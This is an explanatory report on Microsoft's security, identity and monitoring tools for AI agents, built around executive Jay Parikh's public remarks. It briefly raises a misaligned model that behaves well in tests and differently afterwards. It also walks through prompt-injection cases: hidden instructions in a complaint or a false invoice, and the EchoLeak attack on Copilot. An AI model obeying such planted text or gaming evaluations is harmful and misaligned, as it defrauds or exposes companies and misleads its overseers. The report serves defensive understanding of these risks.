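# Jay Parikh on security, identity and governance for AI agents

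## Parikh's role at Microsoft and his years in cloud security

Jay Parikh heads CoreAI, the Microsoft division that builds the company's platform for AI agents and its tools for programmers. An AI agent is software in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools, such as a database search or an email program, with some freedom in how it reaches a goal. Companies that give agents access to their own records have to decide whose authority an agent acts under, what it may access, and how anyone would notice if it went wrong. Parikh has a large say in this because CoreAI sets many of the defaults for developers on Microsoft's platform. He also came to Microsoft from the security business, where he ran Lacework, which sold software for detecting break-ins in cloud systems (computers and storage that a business rents from a provider such as Amazon). But his own remarks on securing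 agents are few and mostly general, and colleagues in Microsoft's security division have presented much of the company's public case.

Parikh became known at Facebook, where he was head of infrastructure and vice president of engineering for a little over eleven years, from 2009 to 2021. In Techstrong TV's *From Facebook to Lacework* (2021), he said the job ran "from the dirt to the device". His teams chose the sites for data centers, designed the machines and the network inside them, and wrote the software that ran on top. He compared the result to a public cloud with Facebook as its only customer. The number of users grew from 300 million to about 3.5 billion while he was there.

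Parikh had planned only to help out at Lacework. David Hatfield, a colleague from his early years at the internet company Akamai, called him in the spring of 2021. Parikh became an adviser in May and co-chief executive in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lacework co-CEOs’ combined leadership sets the course for accelerated growth* (2021). Hatfield ran sales and operations, while Parikh ran product and engineering. By 2023 Parikh was chief executive. Fortinet, a maker of network-security equipment, bought Lacework in 2024. Parikh joined Microsoft at the end of October that year and spent a couple of months "ramping up", as he said in Runtime's *Microsoft's Jay Parikh*, before CoreAI began in January 2025.

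### What CoreAI controls, and what it does not

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, created the division in a memo to staff, *Introducing CoreAI* (2025). He merged Microsoft's developer division with its AI platform group and added several teams from the office of the chief technology officer, one of which worked on the software that runs agents. The new division was responsible for Azure AI Foundry (since renamed Microsoft Foundry), a platform for building and running AI applications and agents; GitHub, where programmers store and review code, and its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot; and the code editor VS Code. Parikh still held the post in November 2026, when GitHub (2026) described his organization as building the system companies need to "build, ship, and run AI agents".

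Parikh's role centers on developers. At a town hall soon after the division began, he gave its mission as "to empower every developer to shape the future with AI". The five lessons that Microsoft drew from the event in *Accelerating the AI Platform Shift* concern speed, adaptability, simplicity, teamwork and measurement, not security. The word "security" appears once in Nadella's memo, in a passage about the cloud business under another executive, Scott Guthrie.

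Entra, the service that gives a company's employees and programs their accounts and checks their log-ins, belongs to Microsoft's security division, not to CoreAI. Charlie Bell ran that division when CoreAI began, and HatchWorks' *Beware of Double Agents* gives his full title as covering security, compliance, identity and management. The division's blog still listed Entra among its products in October 2026, when it published Nadim Abdo's *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (2026). Nadella asked Parikh to work closely with Bell and four other executives, but the stated purpose was performance and efficiency.

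When Parikh talks about agent identity, he is usually describing a connection between his platform and a product built by engineers who don't report to him. He described two such connections in a 2025 episode of the Analyse Asia podcast, *Raise Your Level of AI Ambition*. An agent deployed from Foundry automatically gets an ID that Entra tracks, and its requests for data first go through checks in Purview, Microsoft's system for governing company data. He presented both as ways to tie agents into "the rest of Microsoft security portfolio".

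### Agents and access

A retailer might use an agent to handle complaints about late parcels. The agent reads a complaint, looks up the order, perhaps checks the courier's records, and can issue a refund. A conventional program would follow steps a programmer set in advance, but the agent chooses its own steps and may choose different ones for two similar complaints.

Each time the agent requests something from the order database, the database makes two separate checks. Authentication establishes who is making the request. The agent presents a credential, typically a digitally signed token that expires after a short time, and the database verifies it. Authorization determines what the agent may do. It might be allowed to read orders but not delete them, for example. Similarly, a guard who checks the photo on a badge is authenticating its holder, while the list of doors the badge opens is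 the holder's authorization. In Parikh's podcast example, the Entra ID is mainly for authentication and the Purview check is mainly for authorization.

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. The parcel agent can read orders and refund up to, say, $50, but can't access payroll. The rule is decades old, but it matters more when the program can be manipulated. In an attack called prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads to misdirect its actions. A customer might hide an instruction in a complaint telling the agent to refund every order on the account. Authentication wouldn't stop this, because the agent really is the retailer's and its credential is valid. The $50 limit would reduce the damage by capping each refund.

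The rule is hard to apply to agents because a developer who does not know which steps an agent will take cannot know exactly which access it needs. An agent with too little access will fail at legitimate tasks, while one with too much can do serious damage after a single bad instruction. Most companies will grant too much access at least some of the time, so they need a way to detect unusual use of permitted access. Lacework sold this kind of detection for servers and cloud accounts.

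### How Lacework looked for intruders

Older security tools relied on a guarded perimeter and handwritten rules. In TechRadar's *You’re trying to squeeze and get more out of every investment* (2024), Parikh said that a security team could set up the perimeter, collect some logs and write some rules in a company's own data center. "None of that would work on the cloud," he said. Developers there release new code all the time and the provider keeps adding services, so a rule written for last month's set-up may no longer apply. In SiliconANGLE's *The crucial role of data platforms in cloud security* (2023), Parikh called cloud security a "data-first problem". His approach was to gather a great deal of data about what a company's systems do and have software work out what is normal.

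Lacework's first step was to collect records from the cloud providers' own services, live readings from customers' systems and data from third parties. By 2024 Parikh's list of what it collected included identity data, configurations, known vulnerabilities and the activity of running programs. Much of this data is dull, such as a record that a process on a certain machine connected to a certain address at 14:02.

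Next, the software had to determine which component's behavior it was describing. Cloud programs usually run in containers, sealed packages that hold a program and everything it needs. Containers are grouped into pods, which run on machines, and copies of all three start and stop from hour to hour. Polygraph, Lacework's patented core technology, combined activity across these levels so the model could describe how a service behaves even though no single copy of it lasts long.

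Polygraph used the combined record to build a baseline, a model of normal behavior for that one customer, and compared new activity with it. For example, a payments server might contact the same three machines every day: a database, a bank's gateway and a log store. Those three form its baseline. If the server then contacts a fourth address, the software raises an alert, even though nobody wrote a rule against that address. An investigator might find that developers released a fraud check that morning, in which case the address is added to the baseline, or that an intruder is stealing card numbers.

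Parikh said in 2021 that the company could "detect and understand what the baseline is," so that a change could set off an alert. He contrasted this with the situation of customers who had to log in to 75 tools and deal with a stream of false alarms. The company claimed it could cut false alarms by up to 98 percent and investigation time by more than 90 percent. These are the vendor's own figures, and the 98 percent is a maximum, so it gives little indication of what an ordinary customer could expect.

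Single departures from normal behavior were the easy case. In 2023 Parikh described intruders who leave "little tiptoes", each too slight to notice, and said that fourteen of them together mean "you've been compromised". If fourteen independent events each happen innocently on one day in ten, all fourteen coincide by chance on one day in 10¹⁴. Real events aren't always independent, since one software release can cause a dozen oddities at once, so the true odds are nowhere near that extreme. Still, the combination carries far more information than any single event, and a person looking at one alert at a time would miss it.

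Updating the baseline gives this method a known weakness. Lacework's baseline changed as a customer launched applications or hired people, because otherwise those changes would have kept setting off alarms. An intruder who moves slowly enough can therefore become part of what the system treats as normal, and one who was already inside during the learning period is treated as normal from the start. Parikh came close to this concern in 2023, when he said that attackers could now program AI systems to explore a victim's network in "very innocuous, undetectable ways". That remark is also the nearest thing to a comment on agent risk from his Lacework years, though it concerns attackers' use of AI rather than a company's own agents misbehaving.

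### From cloud workloads to agents

Parikh spent three years working on detecting abnormal behavior in the cloud, and he now builds a platform for software that behaves unpredictably. No public statement has surfaced in which he connects the two, though he might be expected to.

In November 2025, Matthew Berman, who makes videos about AI, interviewed Parikh at Ignite, Microsoft's conference for business customers. Berman brought up Parikh's years at Lacework and asked which kind of attack on AI systems worried him most. Parikh did not mention Lacework in his answer. He said security people worry most about the attacks they do not yet know of, and that AI could break down older security conventions because it works fast, advances fast and learns along the way. With Microsoft's product, he said, an agent gets an ID in Entra, a company can grant or refuse it access and can deactivate it, and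 staff can trace what it did. The exchange appears in two blog reposts of an automatic transcript, *Microsoft's Vertical AI Strategy* (2025) and *Microsoft's Core AI Vision* (2025). Both misspell Parikh's name, so the wording may not be exact.

Elsewhere, Parikh hardly mentions his Lacework years when describing his career. Asked on the Analyse Asia podcast how his career had led to Microsoft, he described moving from Akamai to Facebook to Microsoft, leaving out Lacework. GitHub's biography of him mentions only "a cloud security startup". These omissions are weak evidence about what he thinks, since executives leave things out of their life stories for many reasons, and three years in the industry presumably influenced him. But they do mean that any similarity between monitoring cloud systems and monitoring agents is an outside comparison and should not be attributed to Parikh.

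The comparison has some merit. Parikh made much the same complaint about fixed rules in both jobs. In 2024 he said that hand-written rules could not keep up with the cloud. In the Berman interview he said that agents are "not as deterministic" as earlier software, for which a company could work through a compliance checklist. He also told Berman that agents make many tool calls and connect to many other systems. He was explaining why they increase demand for ordinary computing, but a Lacework-style collector would record those connections.

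His remedies differ, though. Lacework learned a baseline of what was normal and flagged departures from it, while the remedies he described to Berman were identity, permissions, an off switch and a record that people can read line by line. He said a company can deactivate an agent that is "doing something that it's not supposed to", but he did not explain how the company would find out. Someone who reads through yesterday's record of a support case already has a reason to look at that case, whereas Lacework's baseline was meant to give people a reason to look.

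Microsoft's security division has since announced features closer to Lacework's alerts. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, reports that they assess each agent's risk and can block it from making changes, require a person to step in, or shut it down. Abdo presented them on the division's blog in a post whose title calls agents "insiders". The term suits the problem well because an insider already has valid access, so a bad one can be detected only by its behavior.

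An agent's normal behavior varies much more than a server's, and this is the biggest weakness in the comparison between them. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack happens on one server-day in 10,000 and always causes a departure from the baseline, while harmless departures occur on one day in 1,000. About one alert in eleven then points to a real attack, which makes the alerts well worth an analyst's time. Suppose the parcel agent is attacked at the same rate per run, but does something new and harmless in one run out of five because complaints differ and it chooses its own steps. Only about one alert in 2,000 then points to a real attack, which is too few for any security team to keep reading the alerts.

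A company could instead watch coarser measures, such as which databases an agent opens or how much money it refunds in a day. These vary less than the order of the agent's steps, so a sudden change in them is a stronger sign of a problem. But an agent that follows a planted instruction may still behave as it usually does. It might open the same order database, call the same refund tool and pay an ordinary sum, such as $40, to someone who was owed nothing. To catch that, the company would need to check what the agent read before it paid, which a log of connections doesn't record.

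## Giving each agent an identity: Build 2025 and Entra Agent ID

In his first year at Microsoft, Parikh promoted the idea of an "agent factory", a platform and way of working that a company uses to produce its own AI agents. Warren (2025) reported his account of it in *Microsoft is racing to build an AI ‘agent factory’*, written for The Verge during Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference. Parikh had explained the idea to Bill Gates without knowing that Gates and Paul Allen once described Microsoft as a "software factory". He wanted any business or organization to be able to turn Microsoft's platform into "their own agent factory". Developers would start with a model and build around it instead of "duct-taping a little AI to an existing app". At the 2025 IA Summit, according to Madrona's *From Software Factory to Agent Factory*, he predicted that companies that had figured this out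 would look "entirely different" in two years.

A company with three agents can keep track of them informally, but an agent factory might produce hundreds, and a security team then needs a list of the agents and a record of what each may do. Microsoft (2025) said at Build that more than 230,000 organizations had already made agents and automations with Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents with little or no code.

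Suppose a manufacturer builds 40 agents to handle invoices, each for a different group of suppliers. The agents may read invoices and propose payments, but only a person in the finance department may release money. Most agents sign in either as the person using them or as the application that hosts them, according to Techorama's *Whose Identity Is It Anyway?*, the summary of a talk at a developers' conference. An agent that signs in as the finance manager can release money, because the manager can. If all 40 sign in as the host application, the logs record them as one user, so nobody can tell which agent proposed a bad payment.

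The Verge interview contains nothing from Parikh on identity or security. He gave the keynote on the second day of Build, but no transcript of it has surfaced. The one line Microsoft quoted from it in a round-up of the conference was "as builders, our most precious resource is time". Parikh mentioned agent IDs in interviews later that year, but others at Microsoft made the public case for them.

### The case for agent identity

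Vasu Jakkal, a corporate vice president in Microsoft's security business, introduced Entra Agent ID on the company's security blog during Build. The product gives each agent its own account-like identity in Entra. Jakkal compared this to etching a unique identification number into every new car and registering it before it leaves the factory. Jakkal argued that agents need the same protection as people because attackers usually get in by abusing identities.

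Alex Simons, who ran the Entra business, said in *Announcing Microsoft Entra Agent ID* (2025) that customers found it hard to keep track of their agents as teams experimented. Joy Chik, Microsoft's president of identity and network access, reported after the first months of testing that few companies knew how many agents they were running. She argued in a post quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft opens up Entra Agent ID preview with new AI features* that companies have to be able to see their agents before they can secure them. Chik also said at Microsoft's Ignite conference that Entra let organizations manage agents "similarly to human users", according to Security Point Break's *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (2025).

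Satya Nadella also compared agents to people in June 2026. "You need to give them identities," he said of agents, as quoted by Okemwa (2026) in *Satya Nadella says AI agents deserve real "identities"*. The comparison works for log-ins and permissions, but less well for responsibility. A company can discipline an employee who misuses access, and that prospect keeps most employees careful. It can't discipline an agent, so Entra's designers added a sponsor, a person or group responsible for the agent.

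Microsoft also argues from numbers. In *Surfing the AI Wave* (Simons, 2025), Parikh cited a projection by market researcher IDC of 1.3 billion agents within three years, or by the end of 2028. Microsoft has a commercial reason to repeat this forecast. Microsoft (2026) said that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its management product for IT administrators, between May and November 2026. That is about 4 percent of IDC's figure, but the count leaves out agents that nobody registered there, so it can't settle whether the forecast is on course. Even so, 50 million is already far too many for companies to supervise by hand.

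### How Entra Agent ID works

Entra creates every agent identity from a blueprint, a template that sets permissions and policies for all the identities made from it. The manufacturer would make one blueprint called "Invoice agent" and 40 identities from it. Each identity has its own number and display name, but no password or key. The credentials sit on the blueprint, which can obtain tokens for its agents, as Microsoft explains in its documentation. When agent 17 needs to open an invoice, the process runs roughly as follows:

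1. The software that runs agent 17 presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and asks for a token in agent 17's name.
2. Entra verifies the credential and applies any access rules the company has set.
3. If the request passes, Entra issues a token that names agent 17.
4. Agent 17 presents the token to the invoice system, which checks whether that agent may read invoices.

This means the company doesn't have to guard 40 separate passwords. It also makes the blueprint's credential very valuable, since anyone who stole it could presumably request tokens for all 40 agents.

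Agents can inherit permissions from their blueprint. The developer lists the access an invoice agent needs and marks which permissions the agents may inherit. Microsoft notes that neither step grants anything by itself. An administrator has to approve the permissions, either once for the blueprint or separately for individual agents. For the invoice agent, the administrator approves reading invoices and proposing payments, but not releasing money. Microsoft also blocks some especially dangerous permissions for every agent identity. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) gives the example of a permission to read all of an organization's chats.

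The access rules in the second step are part of Conditional Access, a feature companies already use for employees. A company can tag agents and write rules based on the tags, for example that only agents tagged as approved for finance can get a token for the invoice system. It can also block any agent that Entra rates as high risk.

When an agent acts on a user's behalf, Entra applies rules aimed at the user instead of those aimed at agent identities, according to the log of documentation changes in EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. If an accountant asks agent 17 to fetch an invoice, for example, Entra issues a token with the accountant as its subject and the agent as the party acting for her. Blocking "all agent identities" therefore does not stop agents from working on behalf of users. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* sets out three separate policies for a complete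 halt, covering agents using their own identity, agents with their own user account, and people signing in to agents.

Access also needs review after the first approval, because companies change and people forget what they granted. Administrators can see all the agents made from a blueprint and revoke its permissions on a single page. They can also grant access in packages that expire. If a sponsor leaves the company, an automated workflow can notify the sponsor's manager and transfer the responsibility to them. Another policy, for agents that have outlived their project, notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. This policy would also disable an agent that works only on the annual accounts, so Bradley (2026), in *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs*, explains how to exclude seasonal agents.

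If something goes wrong with one agent, an administrator can disable that agent's identity. Disabling the blueprint stops all 40 agents from authenticating and getting new tokens. Simons wrote that this "instantly shuts down all associated agents", but that may be slightly overstated, because an agent that already holds a valid token may be able to use it until it expires, unless the invoice system checks again. The manufacturer would also have to process invoices by hand until someone turned the agents back on. If a software vendor sells the same blueprint to many customers, disabling it everywhere can break other customers' agents too.

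### From preview to general release

Most of this did not exist in May 2025. The first preview gave administrators a filtered list of agents, and Simons promised the access controls over the following six months. He wrote that every agent made in Foundry or Copilot Studio would appear in the list by default, but a commenter on his post replied that new Foundry agents did not show up. Another commenter found that Foundry was creating one identity for each project, shared by all the agents in it. If the manufacturer had 40 invoice agents in one project, it would have seen a single entry in the list.

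In December 2025, Simons described a much larger preview that Microsoft had announced at Ignite the month before. Agent ID became generally available, meaning Microsoft offered it for ordinary business use, on May 1, 2026, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026). EntraDiff's *Service Dependencies* (2026) logged the matching documentation a day later. Microsoft (2026) announced further previews at Ignite in November 2026.

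| Capability | First release | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identity for new agents | Preview, May 2025 | Generally available |
| List of a company's agents | Basic list, May 2025; fuller registry, late 2025 | Moving into Agent 365 |
| Blueprints and their off switch | Preview, late 2025 | Generally available |
| Access rules for agents | Preview, late 2025 | Available with an Agent 365 license |
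| Sponsor workflows and access packages | Preview, late 2025 | Part of the general release |
| Clean-up of inactive agents | Preview, 2026 | Preview |
| Temporary, just-in-time privileges for agents | Preview, November 2026 | Preview |

Automatic assignment took longest to reach older agents. Microsoft began to migrate existing Copilot Studio agents automatically only in September 2026. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reported that by the end of November every new agent made there received an identity and customers could not opt out. The access rules cost extra, so a company can have an identity for every agent without the rules that make much use of it. itelio's *Microsoft Entra* describes new service plans for these rules, which Microsoft planned to roll out in July and August 2026 to customers with Agent 365 or the Microsoft 365 E7 subscription.

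### A valid identity and a false invoice

The main objection to relying on identity is that it does not stop prompt injection. Suppose a criminal sends the manufacturer an $18,000 invoice that looks like one from a regular supplier. The criminal has added instructions for the agent, in text too faint for a person to notice, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance department has already verified the new account. Agent 17 reads the invoice and proposes a payment to the criminal's account.

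Every identity check succeeds. The blueprint's credential is genuine, the token names the right agent, and agent 17 is allowed to read invoices and propose payments. Jakkal compares an agent's identity to the number etched into a car, which helps identify the car after a crash but doesn't affect who is steering.

In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security, which specialized in protecting AI systems, showed that the danger is real by publishing EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, it could retrieve the email along with work documents, follow the instructions and leak company data to the attacker. The employee didn't need to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.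 A stricter sign-in would not have helped, because Copilot was using the employee's legitimate access.

Microsoft's security staff do not say that identity solves this. Jakkal's post lists "other types of risks beyond identity", including data leaks and weaknesses specific to AI. Microsoft says several other controls limit the damage, beginning with narrow permissions. Simons promised tokens that would cover "exactly the resources the agent needs", such as one file. In the example, what matters most is that the agent lacks permission to release money, so the criminal has obtained a proposal that a person still has to approve.

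How much protection that gives depends on the person checking. If each of the 40 agents proposes 50 payments a day, and each payment takes two minutes to check, the finance department needs about 67 hours a day to check all 2,000, which is work for more than eight full-time employees. The manufacturer built the agents to save labor, so it will be tempted to approve small payments without checking them. It might do better to have a person phone the supplier about every change of bank account, and to give routine payments to known accounts less scrutiny.

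Blueprints also make it tempting to grant agents too much access. Each agent handles one group of suppliers, but the quickest set-up is to let all 40 inherit permission to read every invoice. A misdirected agent 17 could then expose the prices of all the company's suppliers, though it needs only about a fortieth of them for its work. The administrator can avoid this by granting access agent by agent, but then loses much of the convenience of blueprints.

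Microsoft has added filters that try to catch planted instructions before an agent acts on them. Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry* announced one in May 2025 that examines incoming data as well as users' requests. Petri's *Microsoft Targets Shadow AI and Agent Sprawl with New Entra Agent ID* lists defenses against prompt injection among the additions to Microsoft's security products later that year. The May announcement gives no figure for how many attacks the filter catches. Even a filter that stopped 99 percent of false invoices would have about an 87 percent chance of missing at least one if a criminal sent 200 different ones, assuming each attempt was independent.

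Purview can help stop an agent from passing on confidential records. That would matter in a case like EchoLeak, but less for the false invoice, where the loss is money. Detection has a similar limit. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, Entra looks for agents that open unfamiliar resources, sign in unusually often or repeatedly fail to gain access. Agent 17 did none of these things, so its proposal would look like ordinary work, as the parcel agent's $40 refund did.

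Identity becomes more useful once someone notices the fraud. The manufacturer can identify agent 17 from the logs, hold its other proposals, disable it and contact its sponsor. The other 39 agents probably run on the same model and instructions, so an invoice that fooled one would likely fool the rest. That is a good reason to disable the whole blueprint until developers find the cause. A trace of agent 17's run in Foundry might show them which text misled it.

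## Observability and evaluation: Parikh's interviews of autumn 2025

Parikh made his strongest public statement about observability in autumn 2025, in a live interview with Soma Somasegar of the venture-capital firm Madrona, who had worked at Microsoft for many years. When Somasegar asked what Microsoft should do more of, Parikh named evals and observability as two areas where Microsoft and the rest of the industry needed help. Evals are repeatable tests that score what a model or agent does. Observability is the ability to see from recorded data what a system did, why, at what cost and with what result. "Nothing in AI is going to work in the enterprise without observability," Parikh said, according to the transcript in Madrona's *Microsoft's Agent Factory*.

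An audience member asked whether observability included an audit trail. Parikh replied that observability was "the bigger category", which included monitoring, tracing, compliance, audit and some security. Engineers use the data to watch usage and cost, and compliance staff need it as evidence. He added that regulation kept changing and that the field was "super, super early".

The strength of Parikh's claim depends on this definition. The claim is too strong if it covers every use of AI, since a company can get useful meeting summaries from an assistant whose steps nobody records. If observability includes whatever evidence auditors demand, the claim is nearly a truism for a bank, which can't run an important system it can't account for. Parikh most plausibly means that companies will keep agents away from serious work until they can check what the agents did. He offered no data for this,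 and Microsoft sells tools for such checks, but the claim fits the problem of the false invoice, where every identity check succeeded.

### What a trace records

A trace consists of spans, each of which records a single operation with its start and end times, as Microsoft explains in its documentation. One span can contain others, for example when a tool calls a second tool. If the parcel agent handles a complaint, its trace might contain the following:

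1. The complaint, as the agent received it.
2. A model call, with the text sent to the model and the model's reply, which asks for the order record.
3. The database search, with the order number and the record that came back.
4. A second model call, in which the model reads the record and asks for a $40 refund.
5. The call to the refund tool, with the amount and the result.

If the refund was wrong, a developer can use the trace to work out where the run failed. A wrong order record in step 3 points to the database. If the record was right, the fault probably lies in the second model call or in something the model read, such as an instruction hidden in the complaint. The trace is weaker evidence of why the model made its choice. It contains any plan the model wrote down, but that plan may not fully explain the choice.

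Tracing is off by default. To use it, an owner of the Foundry account has to connect the project to Application Insights, a paid store for monitoring data. Foundry keeps no traces from before the connection. Microsoft has good reason for this default, because traces can contain customers' messages and other personal data, and anyone with the right reading permission can see them. Microsoft advises companies to remove personal details and passwords before storing traces, and makes them responsible for telling users about the collection.

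A trace therefore doesn't always work as an audit trail. Each company decides how long to keep its traces and what share of runs to record. If it records one run in ten, an engineer can still find a common fault, but an auditor checking a particular refund has a 90 percent chance of finding no record of it. Removing personal details can also remove what the auditor needs. A company that wants to use the same traces for debugging and auditing has to plan for the auditor's stricter requirements.

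### Good scores and unhappy users

Parikh said the industry was "pretty good" at benchmarks and "one-dimensional evals", but that a team could get high scores, give the product to customers and watch them "vomit all over the experience". He said this was because people's experience of a product is personal and varied, and called the industry's grasp of that experience "basic and not great". He said that he and Marco Argenti, the chief information officer of Goldman Sachs, both struggled with evals.

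There are at least two ways this can happen. One is that the tests score the wrong quality. A reply about a late parcel can be correct and still infuriate the customer, and this seems to be mostly what Parikh had in mind. The other is that the tests cover the wrong requests. Suppose the parcel agent passes 95 percent of its tests, and does equally well on the 90 percent of real complaints that resemble them. The remaining 10 percent are of a kind nobody tested, such as parcels the courier left with a neighbor, and the agent handles only half of those correctly. Its true success rate is:

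0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.905, or 90.5 percent.

The 4.5-point drop nearly doubles the number of failures, from 50 to 95 per 1,000 complaints, and more than half of those 95 come from the untested tenth. Running ten times as many tests of the old kind would only give the retailer a more precise estimate of the 95 percent. The average also hides who is affected. If couriers leave parcels with neighbors mainly in apartment blocks, many residents there will find that the agent fails about half the time, and they would reject it regardless of its average score.

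### Testing agents after release

Foundry's main remedy is to keep testing once an agent is in use. In *Generally Available*, on Microsoft's developer blog, skohlmeier (2026) explains why a test before release goes out of date. The provider updates the model, someone edits the agent's instructions, the documents it searches go stale, and users ask things that nobody thought to test.

Foundry can run the same tests while a developer is working, whenever someone changes the code, and on a sample of live requests. Each test uses an evaluator, a program that scores one aspect of the agent's work. For example, one evaluator scores whether an answer is supported by the documents the agent found, and another scores whether the agent found the right documents. Comparing the two scores helps a team tell whether the agent made something up or searched poorly. Developers can also write their own evaluators.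 Some are ordinary code, such as a check that no refund exceeds $50, while others have a language model grade answers on a written scale. A company can set an alert for when a score falls too low, and an engineer can go straight from the score to the trace behind it.

Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 complaints a day and evaluates 100 of them. One day's sample can't reliably distinguish 90.5 percent from 95, because chance typically moves the result by about three points. A week's sample of 700 reduces this variation to about one point, so the problem should become visible.

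That assumes the evaluator recognizes bad answers. Live complaints don't come with known correct answers, as the original tests could, so the evaluator has to judge each reply without one. If it passed every good reply but caught only half of the bad ones, it would report a success rate of about 95.25 percent, and the retailer would conclude that the agent was doing as well as in testing.

People therefore need to check the evaluators as well, and Microsoft has since added tools for this. In November 2026 it released a preview feature that lets experts rate and comment on traces (Dotson, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models*). On another Microsoft blog, Jaloza (2026) argued in *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations* that fixed reference answers capture only some of what agents produce, and that experts should refine reusable scoring guides. This argument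 resembles Parikh's complaint of a year earlier, although there is no evidence that he prompted the change.

Expert review catches common faults more reliably than rare ones. Microsoft's *Turn Human Feedback into a Reusable Quality Bar for AI Agents* (2026) describes a team that reviewed 50 of the 10,000 conversations its agent handled in a week. If the parcel agent's staff picked 50 at random, they would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one failure from the untested tenth. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, the chance would be only 5 percent. Such a low chance of detection may be acceptable for clumsy wording, but not for leaked bank details.

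### Attacking your own agent

Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so companies look for weaknesses by attacking their own systems, a practice called red teaming. In the autumn 2025 episode of Analyse Asia, host Bernard Leong asked Parikh about responsible AI as developers were running increasingly autonomous agents. Parikh said that security was "baked in from the start" and described a red teaming agent in Foundry that attacks a customer's application and helps developers find where the application might "go off into places that you don't want your customers to experience".

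According to Microsoft, the tool sends attacks, scores each response and produces a scorecard. Its main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Agents need different tests from chatbots because an attack can arrive through a tool the agent uses. Microsoft (2025) described a test in which a harmless user request leads the agent to an email or document containing a hidden attack. An evaluator then checks whether the agent carried out the attack. Another test fills simulated databases with invented personal data and tries to make the agent reveal it. The tool also tests for actions the company prohibits, such as unapproved password changes, but a person must first confirm the list.

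The manufacturer could use this method to send agent 17 200 false invoices. If six led the agent to propose a payment to the wrong account, the attack success rate would be 3 percent. If none did, the manufacturer could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate for invoices of this kind was below 1.5 percent. It would learn much less about other kinds of attack. The tool had more than 20 attack strategies in November 2025, but criminals could invent others.

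Foundry also checks for harmful output, including violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate. A separate check, task adherence, assesses whether an agent pursued the user's goal, obeyed its rules and used only permitted tools and steps. A parcel agent that settled a complaint correctly but also read the payroll database would fail. Microsoft made its built-in safety evaluators generally available in March 2026. It released a preview of task adherence for agents in November 2025, both as a red-teaming test and as a control on running agents. No general release of task adherence appears to have been announced.

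All three interviews deal with errors, compliance and security, but Parikh does not discuss misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The distinction matters for evals because an agent that simply makes mistakes will probably also make them in tests that resemble real use, whereas a misaligned model that could recognize a test might behave well in it and differently afterwards. A high score would then be weak evidence of safety. Checking live runs for task adherence could still catch such a model, whatever its reason for straying. None of the interviewers asked Parikh about misalignment, so his not mentioning it is little evidence of his views.

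### Foundry Control Plane

Parikh told Madrona's audience that Microsoft would announce more on observability before the end of the year. In November 2025 the company released a preview of Foundry Control Plane, which brings together in one portal what developers need to supervise their agents. Parikh doesn't mention the product by name in the three interviews, so the account of how it works comes from colleagues. A Microsoft blog post by slbird (2025), in *Foundry Control Plane*, divides it into four parts:

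- **Controls** check what goes into and comes out of an agent, including its requests to tools and the tools' replies.
- **Observability** covers traces, evaluations, red-teaming results and costs.
- **Security** connects each agent to its Entra identity, to Purview's data rules and to alerts from Defender, Microsoft's threat-detection software.
- **Fleet-wide operations** is a view of all the company's agents, with each one's owner, health, cost and policies.

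If an alert concerned agent 17, a developer could open its trace, see which policies applied and change its instructions in the same portal. Agents built elsewhere can appear there too, although Foundry receives only the data they send. The case for combining these functions is sensible, but there is little public evidence of the effects. In a testimonial Microsoft published, the car retailer CarMax said it captured and scored every interaction with its agent Skye, but it gave no figures for errors found or harm avoided.

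The parts have left preview at different times, as the announcements by skohlmeier and by Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, make clear:

| Function | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Built-in evaluators | Generally available since March 2026 |
| Tracing | Generally available |
| Evaluation of conversations with several turns | Generally available |
| Monitoring of agents built outside Foundry | Generally available |
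| Expert ratings of traces | Preview |
| Evaluators based on scoring guides | Preview |
| Fleet-wide view and cost controls | Preview |
| Guardrails with a company's own rules | Private preview, for selected customers |

### Harder tasks and fewer approvals

Parikh also wants companies to give AI more to do and to approve its work faster. He told Analyse Asia that people who are still amazed by AI need to "delegate harder things to it". At the Madrona event he complained that "somebody has to do 45 approvals" before a big bank can deploy software, and said companies had to automate such processes.

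Parikh sounded stricter in November 2025, when Runtime asked how much freedom Microsoft's own developers had. He said the company's internal security guidelines came first and were "non-negotiable", and that anything that reached customers went through "a very tight set of tests and checks". Developers who delegated a task to GitHub Copilot still reviewed the code and made sure it was secure before releasing it, he said, and the most advanced engineers used other agents to help check it.

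These positions are compatible if automated checks replace slow manual ones while the security requirements stay the same. If each of the bank's 45 approvals took one working day, in sequence, the process would take nine weeks. Forty of them might depend on questions that software can answer in minutes, such as whether the code contains a known vulnerability or whether the agent has a sponsor. People would make the other five decisions in a week. Security might also improve, because software applies the same test every time, while a person who signs a form late in the process may well assume that earlier signers read it.

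But this depends on the automated checks being good enough, and Parikh himself called evals "basic and not great". His argument is strongest for questions with definite answers, such as whether an agent has permission to release money. It is much weaker for questions such as whether an agent will handle a strange invoice sensibly, where he has said that good scores can mislead. A bank could reasonably automate the first kind of approval now and keep people in charge of the second.

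The checks also need to fail in different ways from the agents they check. If agents get 5 percent of code changes wrong and a checking agent misses one error in ten, 0.5 percent of changes go through with an error. If the checking agent uses the same model as the agents it checks and makes the same mistakes, it might miss six errors in ten, and 3 percent of changes would go through with an error. Human reviewers would catch some of these errors, but they would be short of time, as in the manufacturer's finance department.

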